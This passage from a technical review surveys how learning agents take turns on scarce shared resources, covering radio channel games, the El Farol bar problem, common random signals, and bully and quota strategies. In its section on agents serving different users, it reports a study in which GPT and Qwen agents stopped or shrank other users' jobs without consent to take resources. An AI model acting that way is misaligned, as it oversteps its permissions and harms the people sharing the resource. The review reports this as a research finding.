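| 10 | 0.989 | 0.409 | 0.443 | 0.016 | 0.111 |

(The companion paper defines reward fairness as the average reward divided by the highest, which can't be below 0.5 for two agents. The figure of 0.490 fits the definition in *The Coordination Gap*, the lowest reward divided by the highest.)

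With three or more agents, reward fairness was above 0.9, but the learners alternated much less than agents that acted at random. Both can be true because agents that arrive together can earn similar totals without any of them ever having a turn alone. The learners also earned less in total than random agents, so they didn't gain efficiency by alternating less.

Remembering the last winner helped only in the larger groups. In *The Coordination Gap*, learners with this memory had alternation scores of 0.322, 0.142, 0.062, 0.047 and 0.048 for the five group sizes, which are 34% to 74% below random play. To interpret such scores, Papadopoulos and colleagues calculate how many agents taking perfect turns, with the rest excluded, would produce the same score. Ten learners with memory scored the same as 2.2 such agents, and ten without memory scored the same as 1.3.

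In the runs with memory, alternation rose early in training, while the agents were still exploring, then fell below random play as exploration faded. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that Q-learners fail to connect yielding now with winning several episodes later, especially while the other agents keep changing their behaviour. All the agents stop exploring at about the same time, which can lock them into whatever pattern they have reached. A deep Q-network, which replaces the table of estimates with a neural network, did no better, scoring 0.126 with three agents that saw only positions, compared with 0.134 for the ordinary Q-learners.

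### What changes when ties pay

The Honey-Jar Game rewards partial ties, whereas the channel-selection game penalises every collision. In a simplified version of the Honey-Jar Game, each agent decides once, at the same time as the others, whether to go for the jar. With three or more agents, one agent going alone is not an equilibrium, because any other agent that joins it gets 100/n instead of 0. Going is never worse than staying away, because staying away yields 0 and going yields at least 0. Every pure equilibrium has at least n − 1 agents at the jar.

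Turn-taking is unstable for the same reason. An agent that joins out of turn gains 100/n and cuts the reward of the agent whose turn it is from 100 to 100/n. To prevent this, the others would have to punish the intruder in later episodes. In the channel-selection game, an agent that joins out of turn loses c, so turn-taking needs no punishment.

The results for three or more agents are therefore weak evidence about channels. The learners may have failed to alternate partly because the game gave them a reason to crowd the jar. That incentive would also explain why they wasted so much, while learners in the channel-selection game usually end up using every channel. But the simplified version is only a guide, because the real agents can watch each other approach and hold back.

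To test whether their results depended on the reward for ties, Papadopoulos and colleagues let agents that arrived together split the 100 equally. With three or more agents, the results barely changed. But this rule rewards ties at least as much as the original one, so the test doesn't show what would happen if collisions were penalized.

The two-agent game is closer to two radios on one channel. With two agents, the only possible tie involves both and gives neither a reward, so sole access is an equilibrium in the simplified version. The companion paper reports that the two learners converged to a monopoly, in which one of them always won. The averages in the table are less extreme, presumably because they include early episodes in which both agents were still exploring.

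Papadopoulos and colleagues say their claim is about measurement, not the limits of multi-agent learning. They used a single set of learning parameters and leave open whether better algorithms would learn to alternate. But their results show that equal total rewards are not evidence of turn-taking.

### Bars with limited room

Researchers have studied similar problems since 1994, when the economist Brian Arthur described the El Farol bar problem. In it, people decide each week whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only if it isn't too full. They can't communicate, so they predict attendance from past weeks. According to *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026), Arthur's simulated customers used simple rules, such as expecting next week's attendance to equal last week's. Average attendance stayed near the bar's capacity but fluctuated considerably.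 The minority game is a formal version of the same problem.

Attendance can be near capacity whether everyone goes sometimes or the same people always go. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, cite Whitehead's result that reinforcement learning in the El Farol problem leads some agents to always go and the rest to always stay home. Duffy and Hopkins found the same division for market entry.

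Mori and Johnson replaced the simple learners with language models. In groups of three or four, each agent decided every round whether to request a resource that could serve one or two of them. The agents knew the capacity and saw recent total demand, but not who had made the requests. The 43 runs lasted 30 to 100 rounds each and used models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the newest from 2025.

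When four agents shared a resource with room for two, more than two requested it in 53.8% of rounds with smaller models and 72.5% with larger ones. Four agents deciding by coin toss would overload the resource in 31% of rounds, but would fill exactly two places in only 37.5%. About a quarter of all agents made few requests, and their longest stretch without access averaged 73.5 rounds. Three agents went 100 rounds without getting the resource.

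Several features of the design make these results hard to interpret. Mori and Johnson gave many agents a personality, and those told to be cautious often ended up without access. With three agents and room for one, overloads occurred in 25% of rounds when all the agents were told to be cautious and in 89% when all were told to be optimistic. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs with larger and smaller models differed in more than model size. The 72.5% figure also fits poorly with how they classify the agents. They place 19 of the 20 agents in the four-agent runs with larger models in a group whose members took part in an overload in only 21% of rounds on average.

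The payoffs also give left-out agents no reason to stay out. An agent gets 1 if it requests the resource and there is room, or if it stays out during an overload. Otherwise it gets −1. If two agents fill both places, a third gets −1 whether it joins or stays out. Similarly, in the channel-selection game with free collisions, left-out agents lose nothing by spoiling another agent's success.

*Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) describes an earlier simulation in which 20 language-model agents could talk to one another and move around a space containing a bar. The bar became uncomfortable once 12 of them were inside. According to Mori and Johnson's summary, attendance fluctuated slightly above the limit, and the agents behaved more like people than like ideal players.

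More information about the others does not always help. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of a small language model play six games, including El Farol, for 20 rounds. They varied how many of the other agents' past moves each agent could see. In El Farol, total payoffs tended to fall as agents saw more, because they reacted to the same information and went or stayed away together. Players in the Battle of the Exes benefited from seeing a move in time to respond to it, whereas these agents saw only moves from earlier rounds. Ilami and Heydari caution that they tested only one model.

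### Language models that alternate together

In two-player games, some language models alternate almost perfectly between actions but fail to take turns because both players switch at the same time. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reports results for pairs of Qwen agents and pairs of Granite agents that played ten rounds of the Snowdrift game, in which each player does best by choosing the opposite of the other's action. In 583 of 600 Qwen pairs, both agents switched actions in the regular pattern needed for turn-taking. But 514 of these pairs switched in phase, so their actions matched in every round. The other 69 pairs, or 11.5% of all Qwen pairs, took turns. Among Granite pairs, 107 of 599, or 18%, took turns.

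Two radios that alternate in phase transmit at the same time and stay silent at the same time, so no message ever gets through. A learner that has discovered alternation therefore still has to get out of phase with its partner.

Alternation seems to have been a habit of these models rather than a response to the incentives of a coordination problem. In the Harmony game, where one action is best for each player whatever the other does, both agents also switched after every round in 591 of 600 Qwen pairs.

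Language models that negotiate over a shared resource don't reliably share it over time either. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of agents repeatedly divided resources. In many cases, the best joint outcome required one agent to concede more than the other, so taking turns at conceding would have been a natural solution. But the agent with the higher payoff changed from one round to the next only 16.3% of the time, and this alternation lasted four rounds in 2.2% of cases. The agents did react to failure, changing their allocation after 84.3% of the rounds with a poor result, but they rarely developed a lasting pattern of taking turns.

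### Agents that work for different people

Newer models have similar difficulties in more realistic settings. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, in 77 scenarios where several users' requests competed for a shared resource. It compared teams of agents, one per user, with a single agent that served everyone.

In the setting closest to the channel-selection game, groups of 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for running AI models, and the budget was too small for all their jobs. Paliskara and colleagues scored each group by the value of the jobs it completed, as a percentage of the best possible total.

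| | One agent for all users | Separate agents that can message each other | Separate agents that cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

The share of agents that ever took an action fell from 66% in teams of 4 to 10% in teams of 16 for Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for one version of GPT-5.6. The inactive agents chose not to act, whereas in a pure equilibrium of the channel-selection game an agent stays quiet because all the channels are busy. To take resources, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about 4 to 7 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Opus 5 also divided results among users more evenly than Sonnet 5 and the GPT models did.

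The gap between teams and single agents was smaller in a software project where four users' agents competed to get their changes accepted before a deadline. Teams achieved 81% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, compared with 92% and 93% for a single agent. The teams' main weakness was rarely putting the most valuable changes first. When Paliskara and colleagues told Opus 5 agents the correct priority order, the teams did better than the single agent.

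These scenarios don't directly test turn-taking. Each run covers one budget or one deadline, so an agent can't give way tonight in return for a larger share tomorrow. The users' jobs also differ in importance, so the best outcome is not an equal split. A direct test would give the same agents a scarce resource over many nights, penalize collisions and record who gets access each time.

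## Sharing the channels with a common random signal

Under the back-off rule, agents compete for each channel once, and the winner keeps it permanently. Cigler and Faltings designed the rule for agents that hold a separate competition for each value of a common random signal. Before every round, all agents see the same random number from 1 to K and use the allocation they have learned for that number. An agent that gets no channel for one number may get one for another, so more agents have access. Once the agents have settled every allocation, no channel stays idle.

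### A separate allocation for each signal value

Each agent keeps a table with one row per signal value. A row contains either a channel or "stay quiet", and the agent starts by filling each row with a random channel. When the signal has value k, the agent acts on row k and then applies the back-off rule to that row alone, so a collision at one value doesn't change what it does at the others.

Suppose that the four agents in the running example use K = 2 and settle on these allocations:

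| Signal value | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 1 | Agent 3 | Agents 2 and 4 |
| 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 2 | Agents 1 and 4 |

If the two signal values are equally common, agent 3 transmits in every round, agents 1 and 2 each transmit in half the rounds, and agent 4 never transmits because, by chance, it got no channel for either value. Three agents now have access instead of two.

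The signal doesn't have to carry information about the channels or the agents. Cigler and Faltings suggest using a clock, a radio broadcast, noise on some frequency or the decimals of a stock price. They took the idea from Andrea Cavagna, who found in 1999 that agents in the minority game can coordinate just as well when they respond to a shared random number as when they respond to the record of past rounds.

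If the agents had labels, they could use the public signal to pick a random order of the labels and take channels in that order without collisions. Identical agents can't do this, so they also need private randomness, as Zhang and colleagues point out. They use it to choose their first channels and to decide whether to back off. Once this process has settled which agents win the channels for each signal value, the public signal determines whose turn it is in a given round.

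### Why the result is a correlated equilibrium

Once the tables have settled, every signal value leads to one of the 12 pure equilibria. If aᵏ is the agents' joint choice at value k, then for every agent i and every other action b,

uᵢ(aᵏ) ≥ uᵢ(b, the others' choices in aᵏ).

This inequality still holds when we multiply it by the probability of value k and sum over all values, so no agent can raise its average payoff by departing from its table. The mixture is therefore a correlated equilibrium. The argument doesn't depend on how likely each value is or whether the agents can predict it, so a clock works as well as a random number.

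Agents need few shared random bits. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026) shows that a public signal of log₂ K bits, rounded up, is enough to reproduce any mixture of K joint plans if agents act independently within each plan. One bit lets two radios transmit one at a time, and five bits are enough for 20 different allocations.

In some games, a public signal is worse than a mediator who gives private advice. Because everyone sees the public signal, the agents' choices must form a Nash equilibrium at each of its values, so the signal can only mix Nash equilibria. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives figures for the game of chicken, in which each of two drivers wants the other to swerve. The total payoff is 9 in the best pure equilibrium, 9.333 in the mixed one and 10.5 in the best correlated equilibrium. The paper attributes the increase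 to 10.5 to a shared random seed, but players who both see the whole seed can't get more than 9.333, and they need private recommendations to reach 10.5. In the channel-selection game, a public signal can match the total payoff from private advice, because the pure equilibria already have the highest possible total.

A mediator also needs more information, such as the value of each channel. In the centralised scheme by Amjad and colleagues, two networks compete for channels worth 9 and 7. A recommender uses these values to solve an optimisation problem, then tosses a fair coin and recommends a channel to each network. The network assigned the worse channel follows the recommendation because switching would cause a collision and give it 0. Each network's expected payoff is 8 per round, compared with about 3.9 in the mixed equilibrium.

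Amjad and colleagues also replace the recommender with a form of regret matching and report that the average payoff per network still converges to 8. This doesn't show that the networks share the better channel, because the average is also 8 if one always gets 9 and the other always 7. In the experiments by Cigler and Faltings, regret matching led to a fixed allocation every time.

### How many signal values make the shares equal

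All the agents follow the same rule, and C of the N agents win a channel at each signal value, so each agent wins with probability C/N. The agents learn each row separately, so the results for different values are independent. The number of values X at which a given agent has a channel therefore follows a binomial distribution with K trials and success probability C/N. Its mean is KC/N, and its variance is KC(N − C)/N². Cigler and Faltings write the Jain index as the squared mean of X divided by the mean of X²:

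J = (KC/N)² / [(KC/N)² + KC(N − C)/N²] = CK / (CK + N − C).

For K = 1 this is C/N, the index of a single pure equilibrium. As K grows, the index approaches 1.

| Agents and channels | Signal values (K) | Jain index | Chance that a given agent never has access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 agents, 2 channels | 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| | 2 | 0.67 | 25% |
| | 8 | 0.89 | 0.4% |
| | 20 | 0.95 | 0.0001% |
| 64 agents, 1 channel | 1 | 0.02 | 98% |
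| | 64 | 0.50 | 37% |
| | 384 | 0.86 | 0.2% |
| | 1,198 | 0.95 | Less than 0.000001% |

To get an index above 1 − ε, the agents need

K > [(1 − ε)/ε] · (N/C − 1).

For an index above 0.95, K must exceed 19 in the running example and 1,197 with 64 agents on one channel. The required K depends only on the number of agents per channel, so 64 agents with 32 channels need the same number of signal values as four agents with two channels.

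The formula describes an average over possible outcomes, and a particular outcome can be better or worse. With K = 2 in the running example, the same two agents win at both values with probability 1/6, which gives an index of 0.5. The two pairs of winners don't overlap with probability 1/6, which gives a perfect index of 1. In the remaining cases, one agent wins twice, two win once and one never wins, and the index is 0.67. The average index is 0.69, slightly above the 0.67 from the formula. The formula never overstates the average index, because the total number of wins is fixed and only the sum of squares in the denominator varies.

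A designer who could assign the slots would need only two signal values for perfect equality here. Agents that learn each row separately need many more because their shares even out only by chance. Even at an index of 0.95, the standard deviation of the agents' shares is 23% of the average. With 64 agents, one channel and 1,198 values, an agent wins about 19 values on average, but the worst-off agent typically wins only 9 or 10.

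The formula also assumes all values are equally common. If value k comes up in a fraction πₖ of rounds, the same variance calculation applies with 1/Σπₖ² in place of K. Suppose one of eight values comes up half the time and the other seven share the remaining rounds equally. The signal then equalizes access only as much as 3.5 equally common values would, and the Jain index in the running example falls from 0.89 to 0.78.

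### The price in time

The agents update only one row per round, so they take longer to settle when the signal has more values. In 2011, Cigler and Faltings proved that if a single row takes T rounds of its own to settle on average, all K rows take at most K²T rounds. In 2013, they used a theorem by Nicolas Gast to lower this bound to

TK log K + 2TK + 1.

The logarithm comes from the coupon collector's problem, the question of how many random cards someone has to draw to get a complete set. The last few signal values that the agents have not settled take a long time to turn up, just like the last few cards missing from a set.

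In the running example, T is 4 rounds from the slowest starting position, so the bound for 20 signal values is about 400 rounds. For 64 agents on one channel, with T = 12.5 and 1,198 values, it is about 136,000 rounds. In simulations by Cigler and Faltings with 64 agents, 32 channels and up to 64 signal values, the number of rounds grew roughly linearly with K. This is compatible with the theorem, because the bound per signal value little more than doubles between K = 2 and K = 64.

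Less throughput is lost than these times suggest, because the agents share the channels perfectly whenever a settled value comes up, even if they are still competing at others. From a random start, each row in the running example takes 2.8 of its own rounds to settle on average. With 20 values, the agents therefore spend about 56 rounds in total on imperfect allocations, and this number grows in proportion to K.

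### Yielding more readily after winning often

Agents can do better than rely on luck if those that already have many slots give way more often. They don't know how many agents there are, so they can't work out their fair share, but each can count the rows in which it transmits. Let m be this number. Cigler and Faltings compare four rules for what an agent does after a collision:

- **Constant:** it backs off with the same probability p every time.
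- **Linear:** it backs off with probability m/K.
- **Exponential:** it backs off with probability μ^(1 − m/K), where μ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.
- **Worst agent last:** the colliding agent with the smallest m stays, and the others back off.

Suppose two agents collide under the linear rule with K = 8, one transmitting in six rows and the other in two. They back off with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, respectively. If exactly one backs off, it is the agent with six rows 90% of the time.

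Cigler and Faltings tested the rules with half as many channels as agents and 2 log₂ N signal values. With 64 agents, there are 12 signal values, and the constant rule has a Jain index of about 0.92. The constant rule was the least fair of the four, and worst agent last came close to perfect equality. The linear rule was fairer than the constant rule and took about as long to settle, but the exponential rule took much longer. Worst agent last was the fastest because it resolves each collision in one step, but it requires agents to know one another's counts.

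The linear and exponential rules need more than one signal value to work on a single channel. When K = 1, an agent that transmits has m = K, so it always backs off after a collision. All the agents would then leave the channel together, find it free, return together and collide again, repeating this cycle forever.

### Newcomers and restarts

The fairness formula assumes that all agents start learning at the same time. Cigler and Faltings also tested staggered arrivals, starting with a quarter of the agents and adding the rest one by one, each after the others had settled. "Greedy" newcomers try to transmit at every signal value. "Polite" newcomers know the number n of agents already present and try each value with probability 1/n. With one channel, N log₂ N signal values and constant back-off, the last quarter of agents to join had about 4.5 times the average throughput of the first quarter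 when newcomers were greedy, and about 0.2 times when they were polite.

Following one slot with p = 1/2 explains both figures. A newcomer that claims the slot collides with its holder. The newcomer ends up with the slot with probability 1/3, and the holder keeps it with probability 1/3. Otherwise both back off, and everyone competes for the slot again. A greedy newcomer therefore takes slightly more than a third of all slots, however many agents there are. Repeating this calculation for many successive newcomers gives a ratio of about 5.

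A polite newcomer claims only as many slots as an average established agent has, but it has to compete for all of them and wins little more than a third. The established agents keep most of their slots without competition. The same calculation gives a ratio of about 0.18. So a newcomer that knows the number of agents and claims an equal share still gets less than that.

The linear rule reduced the advantage of greedy newcomers, although the ratio still rose with the number of agents. Under worst agent last, the ratio was below 1, so the early agents did better. With half as many channels as agents, even greedy newcomers did worse than early agents. A newcomer can claim only one channel per signal value, and its chance of winning that channel is less than its fair share of 1/2.

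Agents may also lose what they have learned, for example when someone restarts a router. Cigler and Faltings simulated 32 agents that each had a small probability of restarting in every round. With one channel and 160 signal values, throughput fell to the level of random access, about 37%, when this probability reached about 1 in 10,000. With 32 values, throughput fell to that level at about 1 in 1,000. At 1 in 10, with greedy restarts, almost no messages got through.

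These thresholds reflect how much time the agents have to relearn their allocations between restarts. At a restart probability of 1 in 10,000, one of the 32 agents restarts about every 310 rounds, and each of the 160 signal values comes up about twice in that time. At 1 in 1,000, there are about 31 rounds between restarts, so each of the 32 signal values comes up about once. Using more signal values makes shares more equal in a stable group but leaves less time to relearn each allocation when agents restart often.

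Restarts did much less harm with 16 channels, because a restarting agent disturbs only one channel in any round. With one channel, constant back-off had higher throughput than the linear rule because its agents settled on new allocations faster.

### Wrong feedback and misread signals

In another test with 32 agents, each observation could be wrong with some probability. An agent might take a collision for a success or a busy channel for a free one, or make the opposite mistakes. Throughput collapsed when the error rate reached about 1%, both with one channel and with 16. With one channel, 31 agents listen while the holder transmits. If each makes an error 1% of the time, there is a 27% chance per round that at least one of them takes the channel for free and claims it for the next time the same signal value comes up.

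The agents coped better with misread signals. Throughput dropped only when each agent saw a wrong value in about 10% of rounds. An agent that misreads the signal acts on the wrong row of its table, but with 32 agents and one channel, the action in most rows is to stay quiet. By contrast, an agent that mishears a busy channel changes its table and keeps causing collisions until it backs off.

The Jain index stayed almost constant as misreadings became more common and rose only when throughput fell. At that point, the agents were transmitting almost at random, which made their shares more equal but reduced the total throughput.

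### Deep reinforcement learning with a common signal

Learners can also discover how to use a common signal without being given a rule for it. *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (Danassis, Erden and Faltings, 2021) simulates up to 64 agents that fish from the same stock. At each step, each agent chooses how much effort to put into fishing. Its catch depends on its effort and on how many fish there are, and the stock collapses if the agents take too much. Each agent sees only its own last effort and reward, plus the common signal, which is a number that cycles through a fixed sequence. The agents learn with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method that limits how much a neural network's behaviour changes in one update.

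In one run with four agents and four signal values, agents 1 and 3 fished at values 1 and 3, and agents 2 and 4 at values 2 and 4. The same rota would give four agents equal shares of two channels. Without the signal, all four fished at every step with about 40% effort. In a run with two agents and three values, the agents alternated at two of the values and let the stock recover at the third.

The signal raised total earnings by 258% on average, but a few extreme cases account for much of this. With eight agents and few fish, the stock lasted about 11 steps without the signal and 491 of 500 steps with it, and earnings rose 34-fold. When fish were plentiful, the gain was below 10%, and in one setting two agents earned 9% less with the signal. The number of signal values didn't have to match the number of agents, since signals with between 16 and 48 values raised earnings by 255% to 474% for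 32 agents.

However, the signal did not make the shares more equal, because they were nearly equal already. The Jain index was above 0.97 in every setting, with or without the signal. In a fishery, everyone can fish a little at the same time, whereas agents that use the same channel at the same time all fail. The results therefore show that general-purpose learners can develop turn-taking from a meaningless signal, but not that they would do so when the current holders have to give something up. The learning method also matters, because Danassis and colleagues found no sustainable strategies with DDPG, another standard method, whether or not the agents had the signal.

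*Fair Dynamic Spectrum Access via Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Botelho and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to radio channels. Each agent observes only whether its own transmissions succeed and the slot number modulo 16, written as four binary digits. The agents don't know how many others there are. Two agents sharing a channel can alternate using only the last digit, one transmitting when it is 0 and the other when it is 1. Larger groups can use more digits, up to a pattern of 16 slots.

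Zhang, Botelho and colleagues' agents had a Jain index up to 89% higher than agents using a common reinforcement-learning method when several shared one channel, and 48% higher on average. They report that the time reference improved performance significantly, but they also made two other changes. Their network starts out favouring risky actions, so that early collisions don't teach agents to stay silent, and it learns less from bad results that probably come from other agents' experiments.

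The experiment also changed the rewards to encourage turn-taking. Leaving aside a separate term for sharing bands, an agent that has succeeded on the same channel in every recent slot gets almost nothing for another success. An agent that alternates gets about 0.064 for each success and 0.052 for each slot it sits out. The penalty for a collision is almost zero for an agent that hasn't used the channel recently, but up to about 1 for an agent that has. The channel-selection game has no such incentives, so the experiment doesn't show whether a clock alone would be enough to produce turn-taking there.

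### What the agents still need

The agents have to start their rounds together and observe the same signal. This may be difficult for devices that are far apart or whose clocks drift, which can make them misread the signal. *Attachment-learning for multi-channel allocation in distributed OFDMA-based networks* (2013), a later version of the wireless design by Wang and colleagues, addresses this by attaching identifier signals to ordinary data traffic. Stations then learn when to transmit and on which channel. In simulations, this raised throughput by up to 300% over slotted ALOHA. A perfect schedule carries only about 2.7 times as many messages as ALOHA at its best, so a gain that large is possible only when ALOHA performs well below its peak.

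The agents must also be willing to follow the rule. If the others follow it, an agent that never backs off eventually wins a channel at every signal value, so adding more values doesn't limit its share. Cigler and Faltings assume in this work that agents cooperate. They note that when access costs nothing, an agent that never backs off can keep a channel because the others do better by staying away.

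## Other ways to equal shares, and whether self-interested agents keep to them

A rota is an equilibrium if every agent sticks to it whatever happens. But if agents back off after collisions, a selfish agent can take their turns by deliberately colliding with them.

### The bully

Littman and Stone (2001), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, call this strategy Bully. For each of its actions, a bully works out how an opponent that maximises its own payoff would reply. In every round, it then plays the action that earns it the most given those replies. In the two-radio game, if the bully transmits, the other radio does best to stay quiet, and the bully earns 1. If the bully stays quiet, the other radio transmits and the bully earns 0, so the bully always transmits.

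The strategy soon yields a net gain against the back-off rule. Suppose two radios respond to a signal with two values, each holds the channel at one of them, and radio 1 starts transmitting at both. At radio 2's value they collide until radio 2 backs off, which takes two collisions on average if p = 1/2. With c = 1, radio 1 loses 2 on average, then gains 1 each time that value comes up, so it recovers the loss after two more such rounds. Radio 2 finds the channel busy whenever it listens and never returns. Even an impatient radio gains if a success the next time that value appears is worth more to it than two-thirds of a success now.

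Littman and Stone tested the strategy in a version of chicken. If only one driver swerves, it gets 1.5 and the other gets 3.5. If both swerve, each gets 3, and if neither does, each gets 1. Two Q-learners without memory averaged about 2.5 over the last 5,000 of 30,000 rounds. The results varied widely between runs because in most of them one learner eventually gave way, and chance decided which. Against the same kind of learner, a bully earned about 3.4.

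They also designed Godfather, a strategy that uses threats to make the opponent share. It picks a pair of actions that gives each player more than that player could guarantee itself. Godfather plays its half of the pair as long as the opponent plays the other half. If the opponent deviates, Godfather holds it to the payoff it could guarantee itself. Against a Q-learner that remembered its own last action, Godfather reached mutual swerving, with a payoff of about 2.95 per round.

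Two radios can't use Godfather in this form, because each can guarantee itself 0 by staying quiet and no single pair of actions gives both more than 0. They would need a pair of two-round plans, such as taking turns to transmit, which gives each an average of 1/2. If radio 2 then transmitted during radio 1's turn, radio 1 could retaliate by transmitting in every round until radio 2 gave way.

Retaliating can lower an agent's own payoff. Cooper, Lee and colleagues try to minimise this loss with what they call a Stackelberg punishment, the behaviour that punishes the opponent enough while leaving the punisher as well off as possible, assuming that the opponent then makes its best reply. A radio facing a learner can do this by transmitting in every round. It loses little, since the learner soon goes quiet and the punisher earns 1. But a bully doesn't make a best reply. At c = 1, a radio that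 retaliates in every round loses 1 per round for as long as the bully persists. If it transmitted in only half the rounds, it could hold the bully's average payoff to 0 and would lose 1/2 per round.

### Equilibria in which nobody minds yielding

Cigler and Faltings responded to the bully problem in 2012 by looking for rules that are equilibria from the first round. They assume that each round of delay multiplies the value of a payoff by a discount factor δ, which is below 1. They require a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which no agent gains by deviating after any history of play, including histories that would never arise if everyone followed the rule. The equilibrium must also be symmetric, because identical agents can only start with the same strategy.

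Their rules have two stages. At first, agents without a channel transmit with a probability that makes each of them indifferent between claiming a channel and yielding. Once every channel has a single user, the agents follow a convention that determines who transmits from then on. V. Bhaskar introduced this approach in 2000 for two players with two actions each. Under his "bourgeois" convention, whoever succeeds first keeps the resource for good, while under the "egalitarian" one, the two players alternate.

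Take two radios with c = 1 and δ = 0.9. Under the bourgeois convention, winning the channel is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …, or 10, and losing it is worth 0. If the other radio transmits with probability q, a radio is indifferent when

(1 − q)·10 − q·1 = 0,

so q = 10/11, or about 91%. In a single round, where success is worth only 1, the same condition gives 50%. Because the prize is so much larger, the radios collide in most rounds and need about six rounds on average before only one of them transmits. These collisions cost exactly as much as the channel is worth, so both radios have an expected payoff of 0. A bully has nothing to gain here, because transmitting in every round also has an expected payoff of 0.

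Under the egalitarian convention, the winner gets the first turn, for a total payoff of about 5.26, and the loser gets the second, for about 4.74. Because the difference is small, each radio transmits only 43% of the time during the contest and has an expected payoff of about 4.19. Equal shares therefore greatly reduce the payoff lost during the contest. Cigler and Faltings cite a stronger result by Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers for a different game, the Nash demand game, where an efficient convention has to give all players equal payoffs.

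To measure the loss, Cigler and Faltings introduced the price of anonymity. Their journal version defines it for a symmetric equilibrium as

(highest total payoff in any equilibrium) / (expected total payoff in the symmetric equilibrium).

The 2012 definition of the price of anonymity uses the highest total under any strategies as the numerator. This makes no difference here because the pure equilibria achieve that total, which is 10 for the two radios at δ = 0.9. The price of anonymity is infinite under the bourgeois convention, because the expected total is 0, and about 1.2 under the egalitarian convention.

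Cigler and Faltings state that the bourgeois convention has an infinite price when there are few channels relative to agents. By their formula, this holds in the running example only if δ is below 6/7. At higher δ, all four agents transmit in every round while both channels are free, and each has a positive expected payoff. At δ = 0.9, their expected total payoff is about 2.7 out of a possible 20, a price of about 7.3. The price falls towards 2 as δ approaches 1. It goes no lower because the three agents that miss the first channel compete for the second, and their expected losses from doing so equal its whole value.

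The egalitarian convention works only for two agents and one channel. For larger groups, Cigler and Faltings propose a "market" convention, which combines a common signal with a price for each successful transmission. They assume that each agent values its first slot more than its second. An authority can then set the price so that each agent does best by transmitting at exactly one signal value. In the running example, two signal values provide four slots, one for each agent. Without the price, some agents could win two slots and leave others with none, as under the back-off rule.

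Under the market convention, the price of anonymity is finite. With six agents, three channels, two signal values and δ = 0.9, it stayed below about 2.6 for collision costs up to 5. At c = 1 the agents needed fewer than eight rounds on average to settle, however patient they were. The calculations don't subtract the price agents pay for each transmission, so the agents would be worse off than these figures suggest unless the authority returned the money.

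The exact equilibrium is also hard to compute, because the computation time grows exponentially with the number of signal values. Cigler and Faltings show that patient agents don't need it. If agents without a slot transmit with any fixed probability, the contest takes a finite time on average, and the payoff lost during it is small compared with that from a long future of guaranteed turns. For δ close enough to 1, deviating can therefore raise an agent's payoff by only a small fraction. Cigler and Faltings left open which convention is the most efficient.

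(They also consider a strategy without a convention, in which all agents transmit at the rate that maximises their common payoff and punish anyone who transmits more. For two radios they give its price of anonymity as 4(1 + c), but this counts only one radio's payoff. The correct figure is 2(1 + c), or 4 at c = 1. In the running example it is about 5.5.)

### Courtesy with a quota

A monitor can enforce a limit on use instead of charging a price. In *Courtesy as a Means to Coordinate*, Danassis and Faltings (2019) combine the back-off rule with a common signal and a quota. They call backing off with a constant probability "courtesy". The signal has N/C values, rounded up, and under the quota each agent may succeed at only one of them per cycle. A monitoring authority, such as a wireless access point, records each agent's successes and punishes agents that exceed the quota, for example by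 refusing to forward their data.

An agent can't use a second slot, so it has no reason to compete for one, and every agent knows that a slot will be left for it. Danassis and Faltings prove that courtesy is then an approximate subgame-perfect equilibrium. For any ε above 0, courteous agents earn more than 1 − ε times the best possible payoff if δ is close enough to 1, because patient agents lose little by waiting, as with the market convention.

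Danassis and Faltings describe one way to enforce the quota with artificial money. Suppose each agent starts with 100 units, a slot costs 100, and the monitor keeps a commission of 1%. An agent that succeeds gets back 99, so it can't afford another slot in that cycle. In the next cycle the fee falls to 99, so the agent can take part again. After a collision, the monitor refunds the full fee. The scheme limits an agent's average use more than its use in each cycle. An agent that sits out the first cycle still has 100 units when the fee is 99. It can succeed once, get back 98.01, and have 99.01, enough for a second slot in the same cycle.

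They compared the rule with several bandit algorithms over a million rounds, averaging the results of 128 runs per setting. The smallest setting, with four agents, two channels and a collision cost of 1, is the running example. EXP4, which is related to EXP3, chooses among the recommendations of a set of experts.

| Four agents, two channels | Jain index | Discounted payoff per agent |
|---|---|---|
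| Courtesy with a quota | 1.00 | 45.4 |
| EXP3 | 0.50 | −72.4 |
| EXP3, learning separately for each signal value | 0.70 | −72.4 |
| EXP4 | 1.00 | −59.0 |

With δ = 0.99, four agents that shared the channels perfectly from the first round would each earn 50, so the courteous agents lost about a tenth of this by having to learn. EXP3 ended with the same Jain index as a pure equilibrium. EXP4 shared the channels equally, but Danassis and Faltings had restricted its experts to fair allocations to make the larger simulations feasible.

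The payoffs mostly reflect the first few hundred rounds, because a payoff 500 rounds later counts less than 1% as much. This matters more in large groups. With 256 agents and 16 channels, even the courteous agents lost 23 each, because the early collisions outweighed all later payoffs. When Danassis and Faltings counted roughly the first 65,000 rounds at full value, the courteous agents earned about 4,060 each, close to the maximum, while the bandit learners lost about 60,000 or more.

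In the simulations, courteous agents reached full use of the channels more than 100 times sooner than the bandit learners came close to it. But every agent was programmed to obey the quota, so the experiments show only how fast the rule works among obedient agents. Its resistance to bullies depends on the theorem and on effective punishment. An access point that refuses to forward a bully's data removes the bully's gain, but the bully's signal still interferes with everyone else's. The monitors also have to recognise individual agents, which the original back-off rule did not require.

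### Rotating over channels of unknown quality

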